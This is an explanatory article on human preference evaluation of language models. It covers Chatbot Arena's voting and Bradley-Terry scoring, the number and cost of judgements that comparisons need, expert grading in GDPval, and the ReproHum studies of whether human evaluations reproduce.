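# Human preference evaluation of language models: cost, replicability and distance from end users

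## How human preference evaluation works and who relies on it

Human preference evaluation compares language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, by asking people which of two answers they prefer. It developed alongside an older method, the benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a multiple-choice exam that a computer marks. Either method can produce a leaderboard, a published ranking of models.

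In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explained why researchers wanted an alternative to benchmarks. They accepted that fixed tests with known answers are cheap and reproducible. But the questions are seldom open-ended and can leak into new models' training data, and many complex tasks have no agreed right answer. For example, people can say which of two condolence letters they would rather send, even though nobody can write an answer key for one.

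### From one judgement to a ranking

A person types a request, called a prompt. Two models answer it, and the answers appear side by side without the models' names. The person reads both and picks one or declares a tie. This choice is called a preference judgement, and the person who makes it is called a rater, whether paid or unpaid. The result goes into a table of wins, where each cell holds the number of times one model beat another.

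Chiang and colleagues asked voters to compare pairs of answers because they thought it difficult to hold a large crowd to one marking scheme. If raters mark each answer out of ten, one rater's seven may be another's nine. Raters still disagree when they compare pairs. When graduate students fact-checked a sample of the answers and gave their own judgements, they agreed with the original voters 73% to 83% of the time and with each other 79% to 90% of the time. The researchers attributed most of the disagreement between students to prompts with no single right answer, and most of the additional disagreement between students and voters to factual errors the voters had missed.

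A table of wins is not yet a ranking, since some pairs of models may have met thousands of times and others never. The usual remedy is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that turns many pairwise results into one strength score per model. On the scale that most leaderboards use, the probability that model A beats model B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a) / 400))

where a is A's score and b is B's. If the scores are equal, the probability is one half. If A leads by 100 points, the exponent is −0.25, ten to that power is about 0.562, and 1 divided by 1.562 is 0.64. So the stronger model wins about 64% of decisive comparisons. With a lead of 10 points the same sum gives 51.4%, or fewer than three more wins than losses in every hundred comparisons. Only the gap between two scores matters: adding 500 points to every model would change no prediction.

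Software finds the scores by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the scores that make the recorded wins and losses most probable. Suppose A beats B in 64 of 100 comparisons, B beats C in 64 of 100, and A and C never meet. The fitted scores then put A 100 points above B and B 100 points above C, and the formula predicts from the 200-point gap that A would beat C about 76% of the time. This prediction is useful, but it depends on the strong assumption that one number describes a model's strength against every opponent, on every kind of prompt and for every rater.

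Ties make the 64% figure slightly harder to interpret. LMSYS, the research group that then ran the best-known public leaderboard, explained in *Chatbot Arena* (2023) that it counted a tie as half a win and half a loss. Under that convention, 64% is a share of points. A model could reach it with 59 wins, 10 ties and 31 losses, in which case it would have won nearly 66% of the comparisons that didn't end in a tie.

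News reports often call these scores Elo ratings, after the chess system that uses the same formula. Elo adjusts two players' ratings after each game, so recent games count for more, whereas a Bradley-Terry fit uses all the games at once and ignores their order. Giving recent games more weight makes sense for people, who improve with practice, but most language models don't change after release, and LMSYS found that updating after every game made the ratings unstable. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, 2024) adds that ratings updated one game at a time never converge to a model's true strength, even where one exists, while a fit to all the games does.

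### Three sources of judgements

Some evaluators hire raters, which lets them decide who takes part and what the raters do. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain, spread across 22 demographic groups, and had them talk with 28 models and compare the models on five qualities. All three work at Prolific, a company that sells access to raters. For *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025) drew on more than 2,000 raters, who judged over 11,000 single exchanges and 2,000 longer dialogues with four of Meta's Llama 2 chat models. The paper describes human evaluation of this kind as "expensive, time-consuming and noisy".

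Volunteers on a public website cost far less per judgement and supply their own prompts, but the evaluator can't control who takes part. Chiang and colleagues expected their volunteers to be mostly hobbyists and researchers keen to try the latest models.

The third source is people using a product for their own purposes. A code editor, for instance, can offer a programmer two completions of the same line and record which one the programmer keeps. The prompts then come from real work and the rater has a stake in the answer, but the evaluator needs a product with users, and the comparisons interrupt those users.

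### How Chatbot Arena works

Most of the public argument about preference evaluation concerns one website, Chatbot Arena. Zheng, Sheng and colleagues announced it in May 2023 as an open research project (*Chatbot Arena*, 2023). It later became a company, first called LMArena and now Arena. Its chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, co-wrote the 2024 paper, so that paper's account of the site comes from people with an interest in it.

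In the site's main mode, a "battle", the visitor types any prompt and two unnamed models answer. Visitors can vote at once or continue the conversation until they prefer one model. The 2024 version of the site also offered buttons for "tie" and "both are bad". According to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026), the site reveals both names after the vote and draws new models for the next response. Visitors can also compare two named models of their choice, but Arena's *FAQ* states that only votes cast while the names are hidden count towards the ranking.

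Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) limits the leaderboard to models that are publicly available or will be within two weeks, and requires at least 1,000 votes before a model appears. Developers may also test several variants of an unreleased model under codenames and receive the results privately. Outside researchers have criticised this practice for distorting the ranking. At least one model in every battle must be publicly available, and new and leading models can appear in battles more often than others.

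Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) reports that University of Michigan researchers compared several rating systems on two sets of crowdsourced judgements and found that Bradley-Terry rankings were accurate only when each model had a similar number of comparisons. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that since July 2025 Arena has given less weight to each battle between models that meet often and more to each battle between models that seldom meet. It adds that this weighting widens the margins of error, so more models end up tied.

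According to the same log, Arena keeps only a limited number of battles for each very common prompt, which removes around 10% of votes. It also drops conversations in which the visitor tries to make a model reveal its name, which removes at most a further 4%, and excludes people whose voting looks statistically odd.

In 2026 Arena also began to collect votes from people who had not come to vote. It turned 10% of ordinary chat sessions into battles, and those votes have counted towards the leaderboard since 12 May. The prompts in these sessions are longer and harder, and more of them concern programming. The votes showed two new biases, one towards the answer on the left and one towards models from the same company as the model that had answered earlier in the chat. Arena added a term for each bias to the Bradley-Terry fit to estimate it and remove it from the scores. The leaderboard now mixes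 the judgements of volunteers with those of product users, so a score from late 2026 does not measure quite the same thing as a score from 2024.

The site had about 240,000 votes in January 2024. The snapshot of its text leaderboard that Arena (2026) published on 22 November covers 9,241,799 votes and 427 models. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon came first with a score of 1,527, another Gemini 4 model came second with 1,520, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 came tenth with 1,501. By the formula, the leader should win 51.0% of the points in comparisons with the second model and 53.7% in comparisons with the tenth, so a reader who sees only the ranks could easily overestimate the gaps.

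Small gaps between scores may also be due to chance. In early September 2026, the top two models scored 1,507 ± 5 and 1,505 ± 4, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), so their margins of error overlapped. Arena therefore shows a range of possible ranks beside each model. It defines a model's best possible rank as one plus the number of models whose whole margin of error lies above its own. No model met that condition for the second model in September, so it might really have been first. For newly released models, Arena now shows a provisional score from a model judge, a language model that stands in for the human rater, while it waits for votes.

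### Who uses the results, and for what

Model developers, the organisations that train language models, need evaluations to decide which candidate version to release and what to improve next. They also pay for them. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Arena's commercial service gives developers evaluation results with samples of the underlying votes and conversations, and a company press release, *LMArena Raises $150 Million*, lists OpenAI, Google and xAI among the firms that use its evaluations. By June 2026 the business was earning at a rate of $100 million a year, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). Developers also use preference judgements in training, as Lambert (2026) describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They train a separate "reward model" to predict which answer people will prefer, then adjust the language model until its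 answers score well on the reward model. A developer may therefore be training a model towards the same kind of judgement later used to rank it.

Builder-consumers are people or firms that use someone else's model to build a product, such as a small company that sells software for drafting insurance letters. The company must decide which model to put in the product, and whether to switch when a new one comes out. Arena wrote in August 2026 that two questions settle the choice: which model is best for the particular kind of task, and what the task will cost. Its November snapshot shows how cost can outweigh rank. Gemini 4 Carbon cost about $0.05 for a typical task, while Gemini 3.8 Flash, in eleventh place, cost about $0.01. The 29-point gap in their ratings means that the more expensive model should score about 54% against the cheaper one. The software company might well choose the cheaper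 model, provided that the votes of people chatting on a website also apply to insurance letters. Chiang and colleagues warned in 2024 that the site's prompts might not reflect use in working products or specialised fields.

End users are people who use a model, or a product built on one, for their own purposes. They decide which assistant to open or pay for, and when to rely on it. A general ranking is only a rough guide to these decisions, because people want different things. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), a study of how people try out models informally, points out that two users who weigh clarity and brevity differently can prefer different models without either being wrong. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) found no statistically detectable difference in user satisfaction between the three leading consumer assistants. It suggests that once models are good enough, the interface, response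 style and price may matter more than a few points on a test.

### Repeatable, reproducible, and the three complaints

Understanding the complaints about these methods requires distinguishing repeatable experiments from reproducible results. An experiment is repeatable if others know its design well enough to run it again. Its result is reproducible if running it again gives the same result or supports the same conclusion. If a study's author never published the prompts or the instructions to raters, the study is not repeatable, and nobody can find out whether its result is reproducible. A repeatable study can still give a different winner when someone runs it again.

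Recalculating a result is a weaker check than either. LMArena has published its ranking software and some of its votes, so anyone can run the software on those votes and compare the scores. This can expose a mistake in the calculation, but it cannot show whether new people with new prompts would rank the models in the same order.

Critics of human preference evaluation, and of benchmarking more generally, make three complaints:

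- Preference judgements cost too much money and time.
- Results are hard to reproduce.
- Published scores say little to the builder-consumers who have to choose a model or to the end users who have to live with the choice.

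## Statistical theory: how many judgements a comparison needs and what they cost

The first complaint about human preference evaluation is that it costs too much. A study's cost is the number of judgements multiplied by the price of each. Once evaluators decide the smallest difference they want to detect, they can use statistical theory to calculate how many judgements they need.

### Deriving the number of judgements

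Suppose an evaluator compares two models and sets ties aside, leaving only decisive judgements, in which one model wins. Let p be the probability that the better model wins a decisive judgement, and define its preference margin as δ = p − 0.5. If the models are equally good, δ is zero and the judgements behave like tosses of a fair coin. The evaluator therefore tests whether a fair coin could plausibly have produced the results.

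Even a fair coin rarely lands heads exactly half the time. Over n tosses, the share of heads typically differs from one half by about 1/(2√n), the standard error, which is 0.05 for 100 tosses. Researchers usually report a difference if the observed share is more than 1.96 standard errors from one half. This happens with a fair coin 5% of the time, and that 5% is the significance level, the risk of reporting a difference that does not exist.

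The evaluator also wants to avoid missing a real difference. Statistical power is the probability that a study detects a difference of a given size if it exists, and researchers often aim for 90%. To reach 90%, the true margin must exceed the 1.96 threshold by another 1.282 standard errors, because chance pulls a result down by more than that only 10% of the time. This gives

δ = (1.960 + 1.282) / (2√n)

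and, solving for n,

n = (1.960 + 1.282)² / (4δ²) ≈ 2.63 / δ²

| Preference margin δ | Better model wins | Score gap | Decisive judgements needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 64% | 100 points | 134 |
| 0.10 | 60% | 70 points | 263 |
| 0.06 | 56% | 42 points | 731 |
| 0.05 | 55% | 35 points | 1,052 |
| 0.037 | 53.7% | 26 points | about 1,900 |
| 0.0144 | 51.4% | 10 points | about 12,700 |
| 0.01 | 51% | 7 points | 26,300 |

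The score gaps come from the Bradley-Terry formula, with every judgement counted as decisive. Halving the margin quadruples the number of judgements needed, because that number is inversely proportional to the square of the margin. The rows for 7 and 26 points match the leader's gaps over the second and tenth models in Arena's November 2026 snapshot.

A study with too few judgements to meet these numbers can mislead in two ways. Suppose the true margin is 0.06 and the evaluator collects 100 judgements. The study will detect the difference only about one time in five, and readers may take the other results as evidence that the models are equal. To pass the test, the better model must win at least about 60% of the judgements, so when the study does detect the difference, the published margin will be at least about 0.10, well above the true 0.06.

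### The information budget

Lee (2026), an independent researcher, asked in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* whether a better design could reduce these numbers. Lee allowed the margin to vary between prompts, since one model may be much better at programming and barely different at small talk. The amount of information a judgement gives about whether the models differ then depends on the prompt. Lee measured this information with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which expresses how easily results from one probability distribution can be distinguished from results from another. For a judgement with a margin δ of up to 0.25 in either direction, the divergence lies between 2δ² and 2.25δ². The sum over all judgements is the study's information budget, K.

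Lee proved that the worst-case probabilities of a false alarm and a miss add up to at least ½e^(−K) for any test, and that a suitable test comes within constant factors of this limit. At a margin of 0.06, each judgement adds about 0.0072 to K. Error rates of 5% and 10% add up to 0.15, so K must be at least 1.2, which takes about 167 judgements. A few dozen judgements are therefore too few to settle such a comparison, but the limit is too loose for planning a study, because the usual test needs 731. Lee acknowledges that the theory supports the 1/δ² relationship but does not fix the constant.

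If every type of prompt separates the models equally well, which Lee calls diffuse signal, each judgement adds the same amount to K whatever type of prompt it uses. An evaluator with a fixed budget then gains nothing by concentrating judgements on particular types of prompt.

Lee also considered an evaluator who does not know which types of prompt show a difference between the models. The safest plan is then proportional allocation, which gives each type judgements in proportion to how often it occurs, because the whole difference might lie in a type the evaluator neglects. This is a worst-case guarantee, and Lee accepts that nobody chooses Arena's prompts to defeat the evaluator.

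Reallocation does help when a few types of prompt carry most of the signal. In Lee's two-stage method, the evaluator first collects the same small number of judgements on every type, then keeps the 10% to 30% of types with the largest estimated margins and collects the remaining judgements on those. The first stage can require many judgements, because Lee recommends that each type receive at least ten times the logarithm of the number of types. With 20 types, that is about 30 judgements each, or 600 before the main test begins. According to Lee, the method is worth using only if the selected types hold more than 1.5 times their proportional share of the signal.

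Lee tested both plans by repeatedly sampling from existing judgements. On Chatbot Arena votes, two-stage screening did not improve power on average and sometimes reduced it. On MT-Bench, a fixed set of prompts with human judgements of the answers, screening raised average power across 15 pairs of models from 6.7% to 8.1%. Both figures are extremely low. A procedure that ignored the answers and reported a difference at random 5% of the time would have 5% power.

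Screening also changes what the comparison measures. Suppose model A wins narrowly on most prompts, but model B wins easily on the few about spreadsheets. The second stage may keep only the spreadsheet prompts and show a clear difference in B's favour, even though A would win more comparisons overall.

### How often real comparisons are close

Lee then measured margins in four collections of human judgements: Arena, MT-Bench, Pick-a-Pic (in which people compare generated images) and BigCodeArena (in which they compare programs after running them). The table below covers near ties, which Lee defines as comparisons with a margin of 0.10 or less. Its last two columns give the number of judgements required at the median near-tie margin, first by the formula and then as Lee reports it.

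| Collection | Comparisons | Near ties | Median margin of near ties | By the formula | Lee's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 34 | 17.6% | 0.072 | about 510 | 506 |
| MT-Bench | 15 | 20% | 0.037 | about 1,900 | 1,878 |
| Pick-a-Pic | 5,016 | 14.2% | 0.045 | about 1,300 | about 1,600 |
| BigCodeArena | 66 | 41% | 0.049 | about 1,100 | 1,364 |

Most of the Arena comparisons were easy. The median margin across all 34 pairs was 0.321, or about 265 points, and 26 judgements are enough to detect a gap that large. The gaps between today's leading models are much smaller, and every pair among the top ten in Arena's November snapshot would count as a near tie.

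Some of Lee's claims are stronger than the data support. Lee writes that Arena pairs with margins up to 0.10 need 500 judgements or more, but the formula gives 263 at 0.10. The 500 comes from the median of only six near-tie pairs, so about half of those pairs would need fewer. Lee's figures for Pick-a-Pic and BigCodeArena are about a quarter higher than the formula gives for 90% power, and close to its result for 95%.

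The shares of near ties are not comparable across the collections either. Lee's Arena pairs all had at least 200 decisive judgements, but Lee accepted image and code comparisons with as few as ten. With ten judgements the standard error is about 0.16, so chance can easily make a clear difference look like a near tie, or a true tie look like a clear difference. The 41% for code may therefore be a poor measure of how hard code is to judge.

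The median margin was smaller on MT-Bench (0.285) than on Arena (0.321), and near ties were slightly more common on MT-Bench. These figures do not support Lee's further conclusion that curated prompt sets such as MT-Bench produce larger margins than open-ended sites, which would make them cheaper to use.

Lee's better evidence is that, for pairs of models in both collections, results varied about 1.5 times as much from prompt to prompt on Arena as on MT-Bench. Part of that difference may come from the number of judgements per prompt. Almost every Arena prompt had only one vote for a given pair, so its result was a win or a loss. MT-Bench had several, and averaging them removes some of the chance variation.

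The formula also assumes that judgements are independent. Lee found no tendency for votes on the same prompt to agree, but with one vote per prompt the check could hardly have detected one. In a study with hired raters, the bigger concern is that each rater has consistent tastes. If every rater judges 50 pairs of answers and the correlation between one rater's judgements is only 0.02, the required number of judgements roughly doubles (1 + 49 × 0.02 = 1.98). Using more raters, with fewer judgements from each, reduces this problem.

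### Choosing a margin before the study

The formula requires a margin, which Lee suggests estimating from a pilot of 30 to 100 decisive judgements. In Lee's example, one model wins 56% of 50 pilot judgements, so the estimated margin is 0.06 and the full study needs 731 judgements.

A pilot of this size is too small for that calculation. With 50 judgements the standard error is about 0.07, larger than the observed margin, and the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.08 to 0.20. The full study needs about 66 judgements if the true margin is 0.20, but if it is close to zero, no affordable number would be enough. Estimating the margin to within ±0.02 would take about 2,400 judgements, more than three times the size of the study the pilot was meant to plan.

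Small pilots can still reveal a very large difference or show that raters have misunderstood the instructions. For planning, it is safer to base the number of judgements on the smallest margin that would change the decision. For example, a company might decide to pay for a more expensive model only if people prefer its answers at least 56% of the time. It would then need 731 judgements, whatever the pilot showed.

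The same formula gives the smallest margin that a study with n decisive judgements can reliably detect, which is about 1.62/√n, or 0.16 for 100 judgements and 0.07 for 500. Lee recommends publishing this margin beside the win rates. Readers could then see whether a study that found no difference had enough judgements to find one.

### A worked budget

The company that sells insurance-letter software has five candidate models and would switch for a margin of 0.06. It wants people with professional experience to compare the letters, and it expects each comparison to take five minutes.

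The company can take an hourly rate from *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test of models on professional work. The paper valued 109 minutes of an expert's reviewing time at $86, using US median wages for the occupations concerned. That is about $47 an hour, or $3.94 for five minutes.

Some judgements will be ties. Among the near-tie Arena pairs in Lee's data, the median tie rate was 21.1%. At that rate, the company must collect about 927 judgements to obtain 731 decisive ones.

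| Study | Judgements | Hours | Raters' pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pair of models, margin 0.06 | 927 | 77 | $3,700 |
| All ten pairs, each tested separately | 9,270 | 773 | $36,600 |
| Five models ranked together | 3,710 | 309 | $14,600 |
| One pair of models, margin 0.0144 | 16,100 | 1,340 | $63,500 |

Five models make ten pairs, so testing each pair separately costs ten times as much as testing one. Ranking the models together is cheaper, because comparisons of A with C and of B with C also contain information about A and B. If M models are about equally strong and meet equally often, a Bradley-Terry fit needs M − 1 times as many judgements as one pair, whereas separate tests need M(M − 1)/2 times as many. For five models, that is four times as many instead of ten. This saving is real only if the Bradley-Terry model fits the results well.

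Testing many pairs also raises the risk of false positives. If all five models were equally good and the ten tests were independent, the company would have about a 40% chance of finding at least one difference that did not exist. It could reduce this risk by lowering the significance level for each test from 5% to 0.5%, but it would then need about 1,160 decisive judgements per pair instead of 731.

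Whether the study is worth $3,700 depends on what the company does with the result. In Arena's November snapshot, Gemini 4 Carbon cost about four cents more per typical task than Gemini 3.8 Flash. If the study showed that the cheaper model was good enough, the savings would cover the raters' pay after about 91,000 letters. That would take about five weeks for a company that drafts a million letters a year, but nine years for one that drafts 10,000, and both models would be obsolete long before then.

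The table covers only the raters' time. The company must also write or collect prompts, recruit the raters and check their work. It could save money by using raters without professional experience. The first study would cost about $1,160 if it paid them $15 an hour, but they might not notice when a letter misstates the terms of a policy.

### Expert raters and long tasks

The price per judgement rises much further when raters must study long pieces of work. GDPval, a benchmark by Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI, contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. A typical task takes a professional about seven hours, and the finished work includes spreadsheets, slide decks and engineering designs. OpenAI trained four of the seven models tested.

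The raters had at least four years' experience in the relevant occupation and had passed an interview, a background check and a quiz. They compared unlabelled pieces of work, some by models and some by human professionals, and gave written reasons for their choices.

Each comparison took over an hour on average. Experts took an average of 109 minutes the first time they graded a given task. The $86 figure is probably too low, because median wages understate what such experienced people earn.

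A GDPval judgement costs $86, about 69 times as much as a five-minute judgement at $15 an hour, which costs $1.25. The hourly rate is about three times as high, and the reading takes about 22 times as long. So a study that needs people to read long documents will be expensive even at a low hourly rate.

Patwardhan and colleagues used 220 of the tasks for their main results. Each model attempted each task three times, and three experts graded each attempt, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. At $47 an hour, the grading would cost about $94,000 per model if each comparison took an hour, and $170,000 if each took 109 minutes. Grading all seven models would cost roughly $660,000 to $1.2 million. Experts sometimes ranked more than two pieces of work at once, which would lower the total, but paying them market rates would raise it.

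Even at this cost, precision is limited. If all 1,980 comparisons were independent, the smallest reliably detectable margin would be about 0.036. But the nine comparisons on each task have much in common, and if they carried no more information than one, that margin would be about 0.11. The true figure lies between the two, and adding tasks would reduce it more than adding graders to the same tasks.

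Cost also limited what the benchmark covers. In a later version of the paper, Patwardhan and colleagues say they could not afford to include every industry or occupation, so they began with the sectors that contribute most to the US economy and five occupations in each. They list the expense of grading as a limitation. They provide an automated grader for people who cannot afford experts, but do not consider it a full substitute.

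GDPval's tasks remained in use in 2026, although OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra included no GDPval score (EconoTimes, 2026). Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard*, an Elo ranking from an independent testing company, ranks Claude Opus 5.5 first with 1,866 and Meta's Muse Wonder Full second with 1,857. If the scores follow the usual 400-point formula, an evaluator would need about 15,700 decisive judgements to confirm that nine-point gap. At $86 per judgement by a human expert, comparing this one pair would cost about $1.35 million.

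### Choosing prompts on which the models differ

An evaluation can save money by not having raters read answers that are practically the same. Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested this idea at Cohere, a language model developer, in *Which Prompts Make The Difference?*. After two models had answered every prompt, the researchers compared the probabilities that each model had assigned to the words of its own answer, and ranked the prompts by how far those probabilities differed. Raters would start with the prompts where the difference was largest. Among the top 20% of prompts, the best version of the method produced up to 54% fewer ties than a random selection.

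The models were small for their time, with 3 to 12 billion parameters, and up to ten people judged each comparison. Newer models may write more alike, or differ in ways that these probabilities do not capture. The method also requires the probabilities themselves, which evaluators cannot always get from proprietary models.

If the insurance company cut its 21.1% tie rate by 54%, it would need about 810 judgements instead of 927, or 13% fewer. An evaluator could save more by selecting prompts on which one model wins by a wider margin. Suppose two models answer equally well on 80% of prompts, and one model wins 70% of the time on the other 20%. The better model then wins 54% of the time across all prompts. The evaluator needs about 1,640 decisive judgements to detect that difference using all the prompts, but only 66 using the 20% on which the models differ.

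The evaluator must then make clear that the 70% applies only to a fifth of what users ask. The calculation also assumes that the models are equally good on the prompts left out. But two insurance letters may be almost identical even though one states the wrong sum, and a measure of how differently the models write could easily rank that prompt near the bottom.

Close pairs of answers are also worth avoiding because people may judge them inconsistently. In *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework*, a position paper from Amazon, Elangovan, Liu and colleagues (2024) cited research on recommendation systems in which 65% of users changed their ratings when asked again after a short time. Ratings in the middle of the scale were the least consistent. Elangovan and colleagues expected a similar problem in preference tests, where people with no strong opinion may still say that one answer is slightly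 better. They therefore recommended test sets that bring out models' particular strengths and weaknesses.

### Recruiting volunteers

Using volunteers removes hourly pay from the budget. *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (Sainz, Perez and colleagues, 2025) describes a public event that researchers at the University of the Basque Country organised to compare models in Basque. Over 14 days, about 1,680 people contributed 12,890 preference judgements, an average of between seven and eight each. At five minutes per judgement and $15 an hour, the same judgements would have cost about $16,000, and the researchers would still have had to find the Basque speakers.

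Participants wrote their own prompts and judged the content of the answers separately from the quality of the Basque. If the two judgements favoured different models, they also chose which answer was better overall. Most participants had a university degree and spoke Basque natively or very well, so the event represented educated, fluent speakers better than it did learners.

The researchers had trained many versions of a model and collected enough judgements to find out which parts of the training mattered. Adding ordinary Basque text to the training data raised a model's score by over 300 points in some cases, a difference that a couple of dozen judgements can detect. The event could not have detected many 10-point differences, because each takes about 12,700 decisive judgements.

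The organisers attracted more people by offering prizes based on activity, but some participants voted dishonestly, entering as many judgements as possible to win. If a share r of the votes is random, the measured margin shrinks to (1 − r)δ and the required number of judgements grows by a factor of 1/(1 − r)². With 20% random votes, a comparison that needed 731 decisive judgements would need about 1,140. More votes cannot correct for people who always pick the same side or try to help a particular model, because their choices can shift the result. Sainz and colleagues used automatic rules and manual checks to find dishonest participants and banned them. Organisers who offer such prizes need to set aside staff time for these checks, even if the judgements are free.

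## Repeat experiments: what happens when a human evaluation is run again

A large study reduces the effect of chance, but not the effect of unclear instructions, mistakes in running the experiment, or raters with unusual tastes. To find out how much these matter, researchers have to run the same evaluation again. Anya Belz of Dublin City University and Ehud Reiter of the University of Aberdeen set out to do this in ReproHum, a project with more than 20 partner laboratories. They looked for experiments to repeat in natural language processing (NLP), the field that develops programs to read and write text. The studies they considered were published before ChatGPT came out and involved systems with narrower jobs, such as summarising documents or simplifying sentences.

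### Finding experiments to repeat

For *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results* (2023), Belz, Thomson and colleagues searched papers published from 2018 to 2022 at ACL, a leading NLP conference, and in the journal TACL. They found 177 that contained both "human evaluation" and "participants". They first removed papers that reported no new human evaluation. They then removed those whose experiments would be impractical to repeat because they had followed participants over a long period, needed specialists such as doctors, or would cost more than about $2,000 in payments to raters. This left 116 papers.

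The $2,000 cost limit removed only six papers, so it hardly affects the estimates for those years. It would remove more of today's studies. $2,000 buys 1,600 judgements if each takes five minutes at $15 an hour, but only 23 at GDPval's cost of $86 per judgement. Repeat experiments therefore provide the least evidence about the most expensive evaluations.

Belz and Reiter's team found enough public information to repeat the experiments in only about 5% of the 116 papers. They emailed the authors up to three times and received replies about 45 papers. For 16 of those papers the authors could not send the materials, for eight the correspondence stalled, and one paper was unsuitable. The remaining 20 papers contained 28 experiments. *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2023) reports that the most common reason for unavailable materials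 was that the authors, usually graduate students at the time, had since left and the files no longer existed. Some company researchers could not share their files for business reasons.

The published estimate that about 20% of human evaluations are repeatable with the authors' help is slightly high. Twenty papers are 17% of the total, and only 15 (13%) had an experiment with every detail the team wanted.

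To check the 5% figure, Belz and colleagues picked another 20 papers at random from a larger pool of 631. They looked for the texts that raters had judged and the form they had filled in, and found both for one paper. One in 20 is also 5%, but a sample this small is compatible with any true share from below 1% to about 25%, so the check confirms only that repeatable evaluations were uncommon.

The 20 papers described 26 experiments. They usually described the systems well but gave too little information about the raters. The researchers could identify the dataset in all 26 experiments but the number of raters in only 14. In five, they could tell whether raters had seen definitions of the qualities they were judging, and in three, whether raters had received proper instructions.

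### Measuring how closely two runs agree

ReproHum compares an original experiment with its repeat using CV*, a coefficient of variation adjusted for small samples. Belz (2021), in *Quantifying Reproducibility in NLP and ML*, took the idea from metrology, the science of measurement. Belz's first example is a neck ring in the British Museum, whose recorded weights ranged from 87.2 to 92 grams, mostly because conservators had cleaned it between weighings. A human evaluation can likewise give a different score because the conditions have changed.

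The formula is

CV* = (1 + 1/(4n)) × 100 × s* / m

where n is the number of runs, m is the average of their scores, and s* is their standard deviation, corrected for the tendency of small samples to understate it. With two runs, s* is about 0.886 times the gap between the scores.

In one experiment, raters judged the readability of questions about children's stories on a scale from 1 to 5. One system scored 4.71 in the original study and 3.85 in a repeat. The calculation needs a scale that starts at zero, so subtract 1 from each score to get 3.71 and 2.85. Their average is 3.28 and the gap is 0.86, which makes s* about 0.762. Dividing 0.762 by 3.28 gives 23.2%, and multiplying by 1.125 gives a CV* of 26.1. A study's CV* is the average over all its systems.

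In *The 2024 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*, Belz and Thomson (2024) call a CV* of up to about 10 good, from 10 to about 30 medium, and anything higher poor. They chose these bands after seeing the results of many repeats, so the labels rate human evaluations relative to one another.

CV* can make a repeat look worse than it was. In the readability experiment, all the scores fell but the order of the systems stayed the same, so a company choosing between them would have made the same choice. The statistic is also unreliable near zero. In another experiment, raters counted repetitions in a system's output and found none the first time and 13 the second, which gives a CV* of 199.4. Counts of zero and one would have given the same value. The number of pairs of systems that stay in the same order is therefore an important check.

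### The first results

Belz and colleagues collected the results of earlier repeats, of which the table below gives a selection.

| What raters did | Raters, original / repeat | CV* | Same ranking of systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked which of two stances a football report took | 20 / 20 | 6.11 | not applicable |
| Rated the simplicity of sentences | 3 / 3 | 8.98 | no |
| Rated how much information a company description covered | 19 / 19 | 34.04 | no |
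| Marked major comprehension errors in translations | 7 / 7 | 38.23 | no |
| Said how strongly they preferred one of two texts | 25 / 11 | 72.34 | no |

Simple labelling tasks gave similar scores when repeated, but scores for more demanding judgements usually changed more. No repeat of a study that ranked systems reproduced the full ranking, although the order matched on a few individual criteria.

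The preference experiment replicated worst. It compared cautiously worded texts with more direct ones. In the repeat, native speakers reversed their preference, while fluent non-native speakers kept theirs. With only 11 raters split into two groups, one or two people could have caused the reversal.

### Flaws in the experiments chosen for repetition

ReproHum's original plan was a controlled study. The team would choose experiments that differed in the number of raters, the difficulty of the task and the raters' training, have two laboratories repeat each one, and see which features made results reproducible. They chose six experiments and asked for every remaining detail. Belz and colleagues report that five of the six had flaws, and list these problems without naming the papers:

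- The paper gave wrong figures, so that some systems looked better or worse than they were.
- The number of items in the paper did not match the files.
- A mistake in the randomisation meant that raters did not see items in random order.
- The paper stated that all raters had done equal amounts of work, but the files showed very different amounts.
- The researchers improvised attention checks for some of the raters. They barred those who failed but kept the work those raters had already done.
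- The researchers combined judgements in a biased way, choosing one preferred rater's answers instead of averaging.

In *Common flaws in NLP evaluation experiments*, a blog post about a later paper on such mistakes, Reiter (2024) blames a research culture that puts too little emphasis on running and reporting experiments carefully.

Repeating a flawed experiment exactly would reproduce its mistakes, but correcting them would make it a different experiment. The team therefore decided to standardise each experiment, correct it where necessary, then run it twice and compare the two new runs with each other. This shows whether an evaluation method gives stable results, but not whether the published result was right. Later reports also compared the new runs with the original. The team also stopped trying to match every detail, because a result worth relying on should survive small changes in procedure.

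### The 2024 and 2025 rounds

The partner laboratories published their repeats through ReproNLP, an annual event in which teams repeat published evaluations. The 2024 repeats matched the original results better than the earlier ones did. In an experiment on paraphrases, two laboratories each found the same order as the original for all six pairs of systems. Repeats of several other experiments also reproduced the full ranking, so the 2023 finding that no repeat had done so is out of date.

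One of the 2024 experiments resembles voting on Chatbot Arena. Raters saw two texts and chose the more fluent one or called a tie. The original study compared a system called DExperts with four others, and both repeats confirmed two of the four results. In the other two, a tie was the most common answer in the original. Averaged over the four comparisons, ties made up about 37% of answers in the original but only 20% in one repeat and 30% in the other. Excluding ties, DExperts won between 50% and 52% of judgements against GPT-2, an early language model, in all three runs, so raters consistently found these two about equal. The runs differed mainly in how readily raters called a tie.

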